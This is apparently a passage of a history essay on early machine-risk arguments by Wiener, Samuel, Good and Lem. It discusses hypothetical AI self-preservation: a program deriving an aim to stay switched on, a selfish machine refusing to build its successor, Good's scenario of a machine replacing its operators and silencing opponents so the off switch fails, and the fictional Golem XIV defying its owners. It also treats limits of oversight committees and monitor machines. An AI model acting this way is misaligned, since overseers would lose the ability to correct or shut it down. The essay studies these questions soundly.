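Ten years earlier, Wiener had been less worried about machines themselves. In December 1948 a Dominican friar, Père Dubarle, reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde*. Dubarle imagined a governing machine that would collect information about production and public opinion and work out the best decisions for the state. Wiener (1950), in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, which he revised in 1954, replied that there was no danger of such a machine gaining "autonomous control over humanity", because it was far too crude. He feared instead that a few people would use it to control everybody else. He also advised against taking Butler too seriously.

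In a 1952 paper, Wiener wrote that machines were much less complex than human beings. He thought their dangers were "merely those of a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not those of an independent will. Samuel (1981) quoted this passage with approval. By 1960 Wiener took Butler more seriously. Hong (2004) notes in *Man and Machine in the 1960s* that Wiener distinguished the industrial machines of Butler's time, which supplied only power, from the intelligent machines of his own, which could do some thinking and communicating.

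Much of the later argument was already in the 1954 edition, including the Monkey's Paw (though the sum is £100) and a warning about machines that evaluate military situations. Wiener thought then that a machine that could not learn would be "completely literal-minded", like the paw. A machine that could learn need not make the decisions that people would have made or would accept, so he compared it to the genie in the *Arabian Nights* who vows to kill whoever lets him out of his bottle. He later gave up this distinction, and in 1964 he expected learning machines to be literal-minded too.

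These are different dangers, because a literal-minded machine keeps its stated aim and a genie may not. Wiener had also explained how learning might change a machine's aim. A machine can learn only to play better chess if its designer builds in the rules as fixed constraints, but if he makes them preferences that learning can alter, it may "change without notice" into one that does something else entirely. Samuel prevented one such change by fixing the sign of the piece advantage. Turing's child machine would have had less protection, because it was to store some of its prohibitions as advice.

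In 1954 Wiener had thought it too early to design a chess machine that learned, but in 1959 Samuel published his results on machine learning in checkers. By 1960 Wiener had also added the argument about speed, which his earlier warnings about wishes had not depended on. In the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), he wrote that the social dangers he had warned of "have risen well above the horizon".

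But Wiener never predicted a revolt. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, published in U.S. News & World Report in February 1964, an interviewer asked him whether talk of thinking robots taking over the earth was science fiction. He answered that it was, unless people got the idea of leaving everything to "Tin Mike". If people let machines become smarter than they were, he said, it would be suicide, not assassination. He blamed intellectual laziness, and estimated that people used computers intelligently in 10 per cent of cases. His opinion of people had hardly changed since 1950, but he had become much less sure that they would have time to correct their mistakes.

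### Samuel's reply

Samuel replied in *Science* on 16 September 1960. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he wrote that a machine "is not a genie", does not work by magic and has no will. He also restated the slogan that Wiener had attacked, that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* quotes this sentence with the words "Wiener, to the contrary", which the Today in Science History extracts omit. Samuel argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions derived from these", by rules that the programmer also specified.

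Samuel's argument is strongest as a claim about where aims come from. An accountant whose employer tells him to burn the books may refuse because he cares about other things, such as staying out of prison. A program has only the aims in its instructions and those that follow from them. More elaborate programming does not change this, since even a program that rewrites its own rules needs instructions for rewriting them. Samuel therefore thought that a gap must always remain between carrying out human wishes, in however elaborate a way, and having a will. Anyone who disagreed, he wrote, must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines.

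Samuel's reply is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to rebel, and it shows what is wrong with the comparison to a Greek slave. It also holds the people who give the orders responsible, as Wiener himself usually did. The choice Samuel offers at the end is less convincing, because it leaves out the possibility that people are mechanical and still have wills. If they do, a machine might have one too. But Wiener did not need to settle this, since none of his five steps requires a machine to have a will, and the bottle factory could bankrupt its owner without one.

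### What "derived" concedes

Under Samuel's account of derived intentions, an intention can follow from the programmer's own, by rules the programmer wrote, and still be one the programmer would have rejected. Samuel seems not to have noticed this concession. A theorem derived from true axioms is also true, but wanting a result does not mean wanting every means to it. The father in the story wants £200, and his son's death is one way of getting it, but he does not want his son to die.

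Samuel had already seen a mild example in his own program, which failed to finish won games when it had two kings against one. The program was following his rules correctly, but he did not want this result, and he could change the rules only because he had noticed it.

The program's derived intentions also did not come from Samuel alone, since its weights depended partly on the games it had played. Wiener made this point in 1964 without naming Samuel's reply. He agreed that in one sense the designer had built all the machine's unexpected intelligence into it, but denied that the designer had foreseen all its new habits, because then he would have beaten it easily. Samuel's losses show that he had not foreseen how the program would play, though accounts differ on how long they lasted. According to Wiener, Samuel lost rather consistently for some time, then practised and won again, while Burck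 wrote that he was still losing regularly in 1964.

A program could also derive an intention to stay switched on. If it aims to produce bottles, and can work out that it will produce none while it is off, staying on becomes a means to its aim. No program of 1960 could have reasoned this way about itself, but Samuel's definition allows it, since the intention would follow from the programmer's by rules the programmer had specified. Samuel wanted to reassure his readers, but his argument shows that a machine could resist its owner without having a will of its own.

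### From checkers to war

Wiener's argument is weakest on scale, because he took his evidence from a board game and his examples of disaster mainly from war and industry. He knew that even a child can tell who has won at checkers, whereas people disagree about what counts as success in war or economic policy. In checkers the programmer can state the aim exactly. Samuel's program therefore provides good evidence for the first two steps of the argument but hardly any for the fourth.

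Fast calculation also does not guarantee fast results. A computer might take a second to choose a plan that takes a year to carry out, and anyone can see unsold bottles piling up in a warehouse. Speed becomes dangerous only if people connect the machine to something that acts quickly and let it act without human approval, which Wiener assumed they would do. On nuclear weapons, he wrote only that he knew of nothing to contradict the assumption that the United States or Russia was considering doing this.

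Another objection is that machines can monitor other machines. A fuse cuts off a dangerous current much faster than a person could, and a factory owner could install a switch that stops production when the warehouse is full. Wiener answered that such "failsafe" devices are useful but work only against dangers that somebody has already recognised. The switch would not help if the factory kept its stock down by dumping bottles in the river. This answer is right, but it does not settle how many dangers people would fail to recognise.

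Wiener came closest to an argument about scale in a remark about history. He thought that people had always had a poor idea of what they wanted, but had done relatively little damage because they lacked the means to carry it out: "human impotence has hitherto shielded us from the full destructive impact of human folly". If so, more capable machines would make the same mistakes more destructive. That is plausible, but better machines also help people discover their mistakes. Wiener himself wanted computers that would show what a nuclear attack would lead to in various circumstances, and when not to launch one.

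Wiener's remedy was to keep a person involved from the start. People ordinarily compare each stage of a task with what they expected and turn back if it is going wrong, and he would have hated to test an automatic car without a handle for taking over. One test of a pair of translating machines is to translate an English text into Danish and back, and compare the result with the original. Wiener called this test necessary but not sufficient. If the first machine always translated "attack" as the Danish word for "retreat", and the second reversed the error, the final English would match the original even though the Danish was disastrously wrong. He therefore wanted an expert translator to choose among the machine's suggestions as it worked.

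Samuel returned to the dispute in March 1981, when he sent comments on the 1952 paper to P. R. Masani, the editor of Wiener's collected works. He admitted in the covering letter that it had been very difficult to disagree with Wiener so much and still write a satisfactory review. Samuel called the paper "level-headed", but thought that Wiener's later writings showed "an almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation". He found it ironic that Wiener, who died in 1964, had not lived to see that his fears were "largely unjustified". In one draft he accused Wiener's followers of "flaying the computer for man's failings", though the charge is hard to connect with Wiener himself, who had called the danger suicide.

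Samuel was right that Wiener had been a poor forecaster. The automatic factory arrived more slowly than Wiener had expected, and computers were most widely used to store and process information, which he had thought they could not do. But Samuel's comments also weaken his own verdict that Wiener's calm conclusion of 1952 was still valid. He attributed that calm to a belief that computers would always be far bulkier than brains of equal ability. He then reported that the gap had narrowed greatly, that a million circuit elements were expected to fit on a square centimetre of chip, and that Wiener would have been even more worried had he foreseen this. Without that belief to support it, the conclusion had to rest on Samuel's own argument about the will.

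Twenty years without a disaster are some evidence that the danger was not close. They are weaker evidence against Wiener's warning, which was about what would happen if people relied on machines they could not correct in time. Samuel did not discuss a case in which people had relied on such machines.

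## Good: machines that design better machines

Samuel's checkers program could change the weights in its formula, but it could not create new features for it. I. J. Good believed that once a machine could take over this work from its designers, there would be little left for people to invent. He had worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park during the war, and he returned to the idea for about twenty years, usually while writing about something else. It appears in a book review, in a lecture on artificial nerve cells, and in a 1965 paper mostly about memory and meaning, where he called the result of machines taking over design an "intelligence explosion".

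Good had a reasonable case that machines could go on improving without human help. His case for speed was much weaker, though he called rapid improvement unquestionable. His remarks on control are brief and scattered, but more careful than his remarks on speed.

### A machine that does its own programming

Good (1951), in *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books*, a section of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society*, reviewed and recommended the book in which Hartree had quoted Lovelace. He noted that Hartree kept an open mind about whether future machines would think for themselves. Good took thinking for oneself to mean handling symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. He pointed out that if future machines could do this, existing ones presumably could too, given a suitable program and some random numbers in the store. He suggested that a machine would probably pass from being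 man's intellectual inferior to being his superior when it could do its own programming.

Good gave no reason for this, and it can't be quite right, because a machine could do its own programming as badly as a beginner and be no one's superior. The boundary must depend on how well the machine programs.

In the same review, Good doubted whether "judgment" was the right word for a computer's choice between two courses, since even some electric desk calculators make decisions when they divide. He later found a use for the word. Good's *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962) summarises, in a note, a 1959 article's proposal that we should tend to say a machine has made a judgement when its designers and programmers do not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected machines that learn by reinforcement to make such decisions.

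By this standard, the desk calculator makes no judgements and Samuel's program probably made some. But the standard depends on what people know, so a move in checkers would stop being a judgement if Samuel spent the 66 hours needed to check it. A payroll program would start making judgements once nobody understood it any more. The proposal is therefore a poor account of what judgement is, but it does pick out the decisions that matter for control, because people cannot check a machine's reasons without knowing them.

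### From the lizard to Newton

The explosion first appears under that name in Good's *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), an IBM report based on a lecture he gave the previous December. Much of the report concerns Rosenblatt's Perceptron. Good defined learning as changing a procedure in response to experience in a way that tends to improve it. The method of making these changes is itself a procedure, which he called "type II". A machine might learn to improve that procedure too, then the procedure for improving it, and so on. Samuel's program learned only at the lowest level, so when its learning went wrong, Samuel had to change the rules himself.

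Near the end of the report, Good wrote that a good enough machine, costing perhaps $100 million, could start designing an even better one. At this point an "explosion" would "clearly occur", and people would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Like von Neumann, he believed in a critical size. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it came near that size, so only a short time would pass between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He therefore favoured trying to simulate intelligence on ordinary computers, where partial successes would come earlier and give people a chance to adapt.

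Three years later, in a collection of speculative essays he edited, Good described how engineers might get there. He reasoned that a baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but human beings have existed for only about a million of them, so the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Engineers could then probably reach the level of a baby at many times the expense, and a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton, or something better. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

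Good treated the time evolution took as a measure of how hard the engineering would be. He described the lizard as "totally unable to play draughts", yet on the first page of the same chapter he mentioned computers that already played draughts and proved theorems. Nobody in 1962 could build a machine that hunted flies as well as a lizard does. Machines evidently don't have to acquire abilities in the order that animals did, so building a machine with a lizard's abilities may be neither necessary nor most of the work.

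The step from the baby to Newton is more convincing. Newton's brain was made of the same materials as other people's and was about the same size, so a small difference in structure can make a large difference in ability. But this is evidence about variation among human beings, and no animal is more intelligent than Newton to show how easily one could go further. In his 1965 paper, Good noted that whales have about three times as many neurons as people, by one estimate, and joked that some of them might be ultraintelligent, but if they are not, a bigger brain is not enough to produce ultraintelligence.

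In 1962 Good guessed, "for what it is worth", that all this would happen in 1978. In the 1959 report he had estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take twenty years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which meant between about 1972 and 1989. By 1965 he said only that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the century. None was, which suggests that he underestimated the difficulty of building the first one, but leaves open what would happen once it was built.

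Good also admitted that machines might reach a ceiling. They might be "merely fantastically useful" for retrieving information, and might translate languages and write poetry at great speed, but without much inspiration by the standards of gifted people. In that case, he thought the main hope for an explosion in science would be breeding cleverer people. But he thought it more likely than not that there was no such ceiling.

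### The argument of 1965

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, put the whole argument into one paragraph. It has five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass every intellectual activity of any human being, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
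4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

The definition does not show that such a machine can exist. Good argues that it can mainly in his reply to B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer who had said on television that building a machine as intelligent as a man was pointless, because it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money. But he thought it "fairly probable" that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no evidence for that figure. Doubling the cost would also be expensive, since he estimated that simulating a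 brain at ten dollars a neuron might cost a hundred billion dollars.

The third step needs more than the definition provides. A machine that surpasses every human designer can design better machines than people can, but Good needed it to design machines better than itself. If people designed it without machine help, and it is about the best they could do, a better designer should be able to improve on it, assuming improvement is possible. But Good also expected that, until such a machine existed, people and machines working in very close partnership would do the best intellectual work. If such a partnership designs the first ultraintelligent machine, the machine must outdo the partnership to make further progress, and being more intelligent than any human does not guarantee that it can.

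An ultraintelligent machine would, by definition, leave human intelligence far behind before it designed anything. Even without an intelligence explosion, it could be the last invention people need to make, if it did all the inventing from then on. The explosion adds the claim that machines would get much further ahead, and do so fast. Good supported that claim only by saying that the explosion would "unquestionably" happen.

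### Testing "unquestionably"

Suppose that ability can be measured on a single scale, that the first machine improves on the best human designers by 100 points, and that each machine then designs a better one. The gains could halve each time (100, 50, 25 and so on) or grow by 10 per cent each time (100, 110, 121 and so on).

| Machines built | Total gain, each half the last | Total gain, each 10 per cent larger |
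|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 150 | 210 |
| 3 | 175 | 331 |
| 10 | 199.8 | 1,594 |
| 20 | just under 200 | 5,727 |

In the first case the total never passes 200, however many machines follow. In the second it has no limit. Yet every machine in both columns designs one better than itself, so the premise that machines can design better machines is true in both and cannot decide between them. (The sums work like those for the neutrons in Turing's atomic pile.)

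There are cases in between. If each machine adds a gain of 100, the total grows without limit, but steadily rather than explosively. Even shrinking gains can add up without limit if they shrink slowly enough. Gains of 100, 50, 33, 25 and so on, where the nth gain is 100 divided by n, will eventually pass any figure, but after a million machines they would total only about 1,439.

The outcome depends on whether the machines get better at research faster than the research gets harder. Suppose that each improvement doubles the speed at which a machine does research, and that the first improvement takes a year. If each one requires one and a half times as much research as the last, the second takes nine months and the third less than seven. At that rate, an endless series of improvements would fit into four years, so some other limit would have to stop it. If each one requires three times as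 much research as the last, the second takes eighteen months and the tenth takes 38 years, even though each improvement still doubles the machine's speed.

Good did not discuss in 1965 whether later improvements would be harder to find. He had come close in the notes to his 1962 chapter, where he wondered whether a brain above a certain size might run into organisational problems it could not overcome, as businesses and countries can. This might explain why people in general are not more intelligent, though he preferred other explanations, such as the difficulty of carrying a larger head. One of the book's editors added that some scientific problems, such as those in psychical research, might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them.

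The ceiling Good had considered in 1962 is also absent from the 1965 argument, though he had not refuted it. That ceiling was below the level of gifted humans, and the 1965 definition covers only machines above that level. The definition does not rule out a higher ceiling.

Good did not need growth to go on forever. In 1962 he defined "explosive" as far faster than ever before in any science. Gains that level off at 200 would qualify if they came within a few months, and they might change the world as much as he expected. But the argument then needs a premise about how long each step takes, and it has none. Even if a machine could design its successor in an afternoon, people might still need years to build the factory. Good's premises therefore make an explosion possible, perhaps even likely, but not unquestionable.

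### Evidence from 2026

AI systems now do part of the work of developing AI systems, so the dispute can draw on evidence from real machines. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company delegates a growing share of its AI development to its own models, which is speeding up the work. Anthropic thinks this trend, given enough computing power, points to a system that could design and develop its own successor without human help, though it writes that this has not happened yet and is not inevitable. It supports the claim that AI is already speeding up AI development with public benchmarks and previously unreported internal data.

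This is good evidence for a modest form of Good's third step. It is weaker evidence for the fourth, because the share of the work that machines do does not determine how much each machine improves the next. A company could hand all of its research to machines and find that each gain was half the previous one.

Economists have begun to study the second quantity. "The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement" works through a series of simple models of how AI may accelerate its own development. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of advanced AI, published a note by two of the paper's nine authors. They take it as established that AI's abilities have grown rapidly for five years, and ask whether to expect even faster growth. They also complain that people have caused a lot of confusion by defining self-improvement in very different ways. Good's paragraph invites the same confusion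 because it moves from a machine that can design a better one to an explosion in half a sentence.

The essay *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* describes a loop in which better software gets more out of the same computers, which allows more research, which produces better software. The loop may converge or diverge, depending on the size of the effects. The essay discusses researcher Tom Davidson's forecast of the time between AI that could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His median was 2.9 years, with an 80 per cent chance of a figure between 0.8 and 12.5. The range is so wide that even someone who accepts the general picture can be very unsure about the speed. The essay gives self-improvement a smaller expected role than Davidson does.

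*Lossy self-improvement* predicts that progress will be closer to linear than exponential. Models will become central to their own development, but as people apply more computing power and AI agents to a problem, more of the work will be repeated or lost. This resembles the case in which every gain is 100. However, this is a forecast, and these losses could slow the loop without stopping it from accelerating.

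### Docile enough

In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Barrat, a documentary filmmaker who wrote a book about Good's idea, observes that people who quote the 1965 paragraph often leave out the end of its last sentence, about docility. The omission matters because Good concedes there that people might not know how to control the machine and would have to ask it.

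The proviso is close to circular, because people already have a good deal of control over a docile machine and would have little reason to trust advice on control from one that isn't docile. Good did not explain how anyone would tell whether a machine was docile, or how people could check advice from a machine that far surpassed them.

The proviso makes more sense if a docile first machine tells people how to control the cleverer ones that follow. But then every redesign has to preserve docility. Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, and asked, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" Suppose each docile machine has a 99 per cent chance of producing an equally docile successor, and docility never returns once lost. After a hundred generations, the chance that the latest machine is still docile is about 37 per cent. An intelligence explosion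 would make this worse, because the generations would pass more quickly.

Good had put the point more directly in 1959, when he wrote that the machines' handling of the problem would determine whether the explosion led to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race". He therefore thought the important thing was "to give them the aim of serving human beings". He did not say how to express this aim, and Ashby's economic targets and Wiener's talisman show how easily such an instruction can go wrong.

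Good answered the objection that machines cannot have motives because they feel neither pleasure nor pain. He wrote in 1962 that homing missiles behave as if they were motivated. That is enough for questions of control, since a missile need not feel anything to hit its target. A missile's designers build in its aim, but Good expected the ultraintelligent machine to be largely an artificial neural net that learned from rewards and punishments, as a child does. Its aims would depend on the strengths of a vast number of connections that nobody had set by hand. Many of its decisions would be judgements in Good's sense, with a logic its designers did not fully understand, so they could watch it serve people for years and still be unable to confirm that this was its aim.

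Good was still looking for a way around this problem in 1982. In a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* quotes, he observed that philosophers were nowhere near solving their problems after 2,500 years, and asked whether people must solve them before designing an ethical machine. He would not rule out building the ultraintelligent machine first and then asking it for the answers. This has the same weakness as the proviso about docility, because people would have to trust the machine before it had told them what makes a machine trustworthy.

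### The selfish machine and the single machine

Good noticed in 1962 that a selfish machine might not want to design a much better one to replace it. He suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In 1965 he mentioned a science fiction story about a machine that refused to design its successor because it did not wish to lose its job. His answer was again that the machine could add new equipment until it had improved itself "out of all recognition".

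Good treated the selfish machine as an obstacle to progress, but it is a much greater threat to control. A machine that protects its position against a better machine would presumably protect it against an owner who wanted to switch it off. Good's solution, a single machine that keeps growing, also removes a natural opportunity for inspection. People can test a separate successor while the old machine is still running, and reject it if they choose. Without that step, somebody has to decide when to stop the growing machine and inspect it.

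He also thought that machines would find it economical to communicate so closely that they could act as one. He argued that sooner or later there should be only one of these "oracles", under United Nations control, because otherwise the machines might come into conflict. If the first two appeared in America and Russia, they could meet at a summit conference by satellite and would presumably decide to join together. He called this "a possible route to world government".

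The tone is playful, but Good passed over a difficulty in the plan. In his story the machines decide to merge without orders from either government. If they can do that, it is not clear what would be left for the United Nations to control. With only one machine, people would also have no other of equal ability to check what it tells them.

### Why the off switch might fail

In *Some future social repercussions of computers* (1970), Good still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades. He emphasised the dangers as well as the promise, proposed an association to deal with the dangers, and wanted people to have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. Turing had mentioned turning off the power as a way to keep machines subordinate, but Good explained why a switch might not be enough, in a passage that *AI Risk & Opportunity* reproduces.

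The machine could begin by recommending its own operators, suggesting good pay and choosing older men who would not worry about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must, if possible, watch the "motivation" of machines, "just as we should with politicians".

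The example is strong because the machine needs no force at the start. It only gives advice, and an employer might accept each piece for ordinary reasons. Experienced staff are useful, decent pay keeps them, and robots are cheaper than new staff when they retire. By the time anyone wants to use the switch, no person is left beside it. Wiener's factory owner had a switch but did not know when to use it, whereas Good's operators might know when but would already be gone.

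For this to happen, the machine must have a reason to stay on, and people must be in the habit of taking its advice. Good explained neither in the passage. The machine's reason could be one of Samuel's derived intentions. The habit is plausible if the advice has usually been sound. In 1962 Good had joked that people would listen to sensible suggestions from machines in "impressive status-acquiring boxes".

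A rule that no machine may help choose its operators would block this route, but a machine cleverer than the people who wrote the rule might find another that nobody had thought of. Good's example shows that a safeguard which depends on people is less reliable the more influence the machine has over them, but it does not show that every safeguard must fail.

The comparison with politicians is partly apt, because voters cannot see a politician's motives either and have to judge by conduct. However, voters can also rely on courts, newspapers and rival politicians who are about as clever as the one in office, while the single machine Good had recommended eight years earlier would have no rivals.

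Good also considered what would follow if people died out. If machines cannot be conscious, their society would be "a zombie world", complex and interesting but with nobody to be interested in it. He gave such a world a value of zero, and thought it preferable to human societies in which a few people live in luxury and most in misery, because he gave those a negative value.

### Good's change of mind

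The 1965 paper opens with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine." Good did not defend this claim at length. He wrote that the machine would give the human race a good chance of surviving indefinitely, and might help solve the problems created by "microbes and men". He valued it at a "megakeynes", a million times one estimate of the economist John Maynard Keynes's worth to the world, but added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the value could be negative.

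By 1998 Good seems to have decided that ultraintelligent machines would probably be bad for humanity. That year the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, and he submitted a short third-person biography of himself, which nobody read aloud at the ceremony. His assistant Leslie Pendleton later gave a copy to Barrat, who quotes it. In it, Good wrote that the opening sentence of the 1965 paper dated from the Cold War, and that he now suspected "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought that people were lemmings, and that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

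Barrat, who had always thought of Good as an optimist, calls this a U-turn. The quotation is clear, but the change was smaller than a U-turn. Good had mentioned extermination in 1959 and had written in 1965 that the human race might become redundant. His 1970 paper described a machine that executes its opponents. He had always thought that the explosion might end badly, but he came to consider that more likely.

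Good's view of international rivalry changed more. In 1962 he had expected the American and Russian machines to join together and perhaps bring their makers under one government. In 1998 he thought competition between countries would keep people from holding the machines back. That could happen without an intelligence explosion or a machine tricking its operators, as long as each country feared its rivals more than its own machine.

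## Lem, MacGowan and Ordway: handing decisions to machines

Good imagined a machine that got rid of its operators by giving sensible advice. Other writers of the 1960s thought that people could lose control without an intelligence explosion, simply by relying on advice from machines that had no wishes and never resisted anyone.

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem worked out this argument in the most detail in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), a long, rambling treatise on the future of technology. Brown (2026) writes in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* that the book received little attention. The first complete English translation appeared in 2013 and credits a Polish edition from 2000, so Lem may have added some of the passages discussed here after 1964.

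Lem dismissed the idea of rebellious machines as an old satanic myth. He compared it to alchemy. Physicists can now turn mercury into gold, but they do not bother, because the same science gave them something more valuable. He thought engineers would likewise be able to copy a human brain one day and would have no reason to. He expected the machines they did build to cause problems nobody could yet imagine, but not because the machines would want what people want.

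### Machines that nobody understands

Lem began with Ashby's intelligence amplifier. He thought an engineer who wrote out a complete plan for such a machine would already have fixed the limits of its intelligence. That claim is too strong, since even Ashby's "slave-brain" might beat its designer at chess, but it led Lem to ask whether engineers could build a machine without a plan.

Lem pointed out that people jump over ditches without first measuring gravity and the strength of their own muscles, as a cautious engineer would. The jumper's brain does something equivalent to a long calculation, but the jumper could not write it down. Lem also described an experiment with ciliates, which are single-celled animals. The experimenters put powdered iron in an aquarium, the ciliates swallowed it with their food, and a magnetic field then changed the way they swam. The field was the input and the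 swimming was the output, though nobody could draw a diagram of even one ciliate. Lem admitted that such trials had not produced a breakthrough and that many specialists disliked them.

Engineers call a device a "black box" if they know what comes out for a given input but not what happens in between. Lem thought black boxes would be the first tools that nobody understood. The man who used a bow understood how it worked. No one today understands every device in use, but society as a whole does, because for each device there is somebody who understands it.

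Evolution had already produced black boxes, in brains, by trial and error and without a designer. Lem took this as proof that it could be done, but evolution had needed billions of years, and he did not know how people could do it faster. He suggested looking for suitable materials in living cells and in the chemistry of solids. He also saw promise in Rosenblatt's Perceptron and in programs that feedback would restructure as they ran.

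Brown credits Lem with anticipating deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks on data. He quotes Lem's remark that evolution's language "constructs philosophers, while ours constructs only philosophies". Lem was right that people could produce a capable machine without knowing how it reaches its answers, but he had a different method in mind. He hoped to use colloids and ciliates, whereas today's networks run on ordinary digital computers and engineers specify the training procedure exactly.

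Lem was less clear about whether anyone could overcome this ignorance. He first wrote that the designer would not know how the box worked because he would not need to know. A few pages later he wrote that nobody could know. If the designer simply had no need to know, a worried government could pay somebody to find out, but Lem's later examples depend on nobody being able to.

### The steel mill

The British cybernetician Stafford Beer had proposed a steel mill with an artificial "brain", which would respond to changes in the price of coal, the supply of workers and the demand for steel much as a body responds to heat or hunger. A body's only test of success is survival, even if it harms other bodies. Lem reports that some experts therefore complained that the mill lacked "religion". They asked whether it might destroy its competitors, and whether it should turn itself into a plastics factory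 if people stopped needing steel. Beer replied that a board of owners above the machine would make the general decisions.

Lem thought this reply only appeared to remove the problem. Whatever general policy the board chose, the machine would still lay off workers or cut their pay whenever the mill's efficiency required it. If it needed permission each time, it would no longer be regulating itself. Without that requirement, it might do its job so well that it bankrupted every other steel producer and brought down the country's economy, whereas Wiener's bottle factory had ruined its own owner.

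Lem gave several reasons to doubt that designers could prevent this by building moral rules into the machine. A rule protects only the people it covers, so a mill that had to obey labour law might treat its workers better and its foreign competitors worse. The machine also cannot detect when it is harming someone, because it tracks only prices and output. A machine that also tracked the interests of workers and competitors would be a different device and a less efficient producer. Rules can also conflict. A government cannot both automate its factories and reduce unemployment without other measures, such as retraining the people who lose their jobs. Finally, a society's goals change, so a machine built to serve the goals of one generation may work against those of the next.

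Lem also compared moral systems to geometries, which start from axioms that people could have chosen differently. This is a weaker reason, because the machine would need only the morality of the society it served, even if other societies had different ones. The practical difficulty is that nobody can express that morality in terms of prices and output.

In Lem's later story *Golem XIV* (1973), the American military tries to instil fixed values such as "reasons of state" in a computer. As Brown recounts, the computer announces that it has no interest in American supremacy, and maintains this position when its owners threaten to dismantle it. Golem understands its instructions and rejects them, unlike the steel mill in the treatise, which follows every instruction it has.

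### A medicine for tooth decay

To restrain the separate machines, a government might put a larger one in charge of the whole economy. Lem imagined that this regulator had to maintain the standard of living, and that its forecasts showed the population growing too fast. It then received information about a harmless chemical that reduces women's fertility. The efficient solution would be to add the chemical to the water supply secretly, since people who knew about it would drink from wells.

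Lem supposed that the designers had foreseen this. The machine must announce all the changes it plans, and a human committee can veto any of them. The committee would certainly veto the chemical. But the machine would still have the same goal and would look for other ways to reach it, such as arranging the economy so that people married later or benefited from having fewer children.

Lem then gave an example in which announcing the change does not help. A medicine that prevents tooth decay causes a genetic mutation, and a widely used medicine that prevents baldness causes a different one. Each mutation is harmless alone, but together they reduce fertility. The machine has no information about genes. It detects only that population growth is lower where people take the tooth medicine, so it recommends that medicine. The committee tests it on animals and finds no effect on fertility, because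 the animals are not also taking the baldness medicine. The committee approves it and the birth rate falls, although nobody has lied or broken a rule.

The genetics of this example are doubtful. If both mutations must be common before they often occur together, the machine would have no correlation to detect until the damage was well under way. Lem called the example crude. But the same thing could happen without genes. Suppose hospital waiting lists are shorter in towns with few buses, because some patients there never get to a hospital. A machine that has to shorten the lists might detect this correlation and recommend cutting bus routes to fund more surgery. The transport officials reviewing the proposal would see a reasonable way to save money, and would have no reason to ask about patients who had not turned up.

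A committee could try to check every such interaction, but the number grows too quickly. With a thousand medicines in use, there are 499,500 pairs to test and more than 166 million groups of three. If every plan had to be published, people would see the machine's recommendations, but not the consequences that the machine has not worked out.

People could catch some harms by watching the results. A committee that tracked the birth rate would notice it falling, and one that counted patients by town would find the missing ones. But Lem argued that nobody can list in advance everything worth watching. He suggested that after a century of successful regulation, every sixth child might be born with a short tail, or people might have become less intelligent on average because intelligent people are harder to regulate. People would soon notice the tails but might miss a slow decline in intelligence,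 so his argument is strongest for gradual harms that nobody is measuring.

The committee also has a difficulty unrelated to machines. If it uses its veto too often, the machine no longer regulates anything, and if it hardly ever does, the veto gives no protection. Lem added that it was unclear whose interests the committee would represent, and compared it to the opposition that had stopped President Kennedy's plans for health care. He meant the comparison as a complaint, but it is also evidence that an institution can keep refusing a proposal its author considers beneficial.

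### Advice that nobody can check

Lem concluded from these examples that people should use such machines to study society, not to rule it, and that the decision "should always remain in human hands". Later in the same chapter he doubted whether this would achieve much.

Lem supposed that machines would coordinate production, trade and research under the supervision of people, who would face decisions with far too many variables to follow. A machine could simplify its reasoning for them, but Lem thought that every simplified version would lose part of the original and still be too complicated for people to grasp. He recalled the fairy tale in which a sage brings a king a library on a train of camels, then a hundred volumes on a mule, then a few large books carried by a slave, and the king finds each too much to read.

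The supervisors would therefore use other machines to check the first ones. Two machines can give different answers without either being faulty, since they may weigh conflicting needs differently. A third machine would just add another answer. In the end, Lem wrote, the supervisors could only toss a coin.

This is right about the coin but too pessimistic about the second machine. Suppose two machines answer yes-or-no questions, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time, independently of the other. Both will be right in 81 per cent of cases, both will be wrong in 1 per cent, and they will disagree in 18 per cent. If the supervisor settles the disagreements with a coin, he will be wrong in half of them, or 9 per cent of all cases. Adding the 1 per cent in which both machines are wrong gives 10 per cent, the same error rate as following one machine. But the second machine is very useful if,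 when the machines disagree, he can postpone the decision, try it out in one town or choose the option that is easier to reverse. It is much less useful if the same people built both machines from the same data, because the two will then tend to make the same mistakes.

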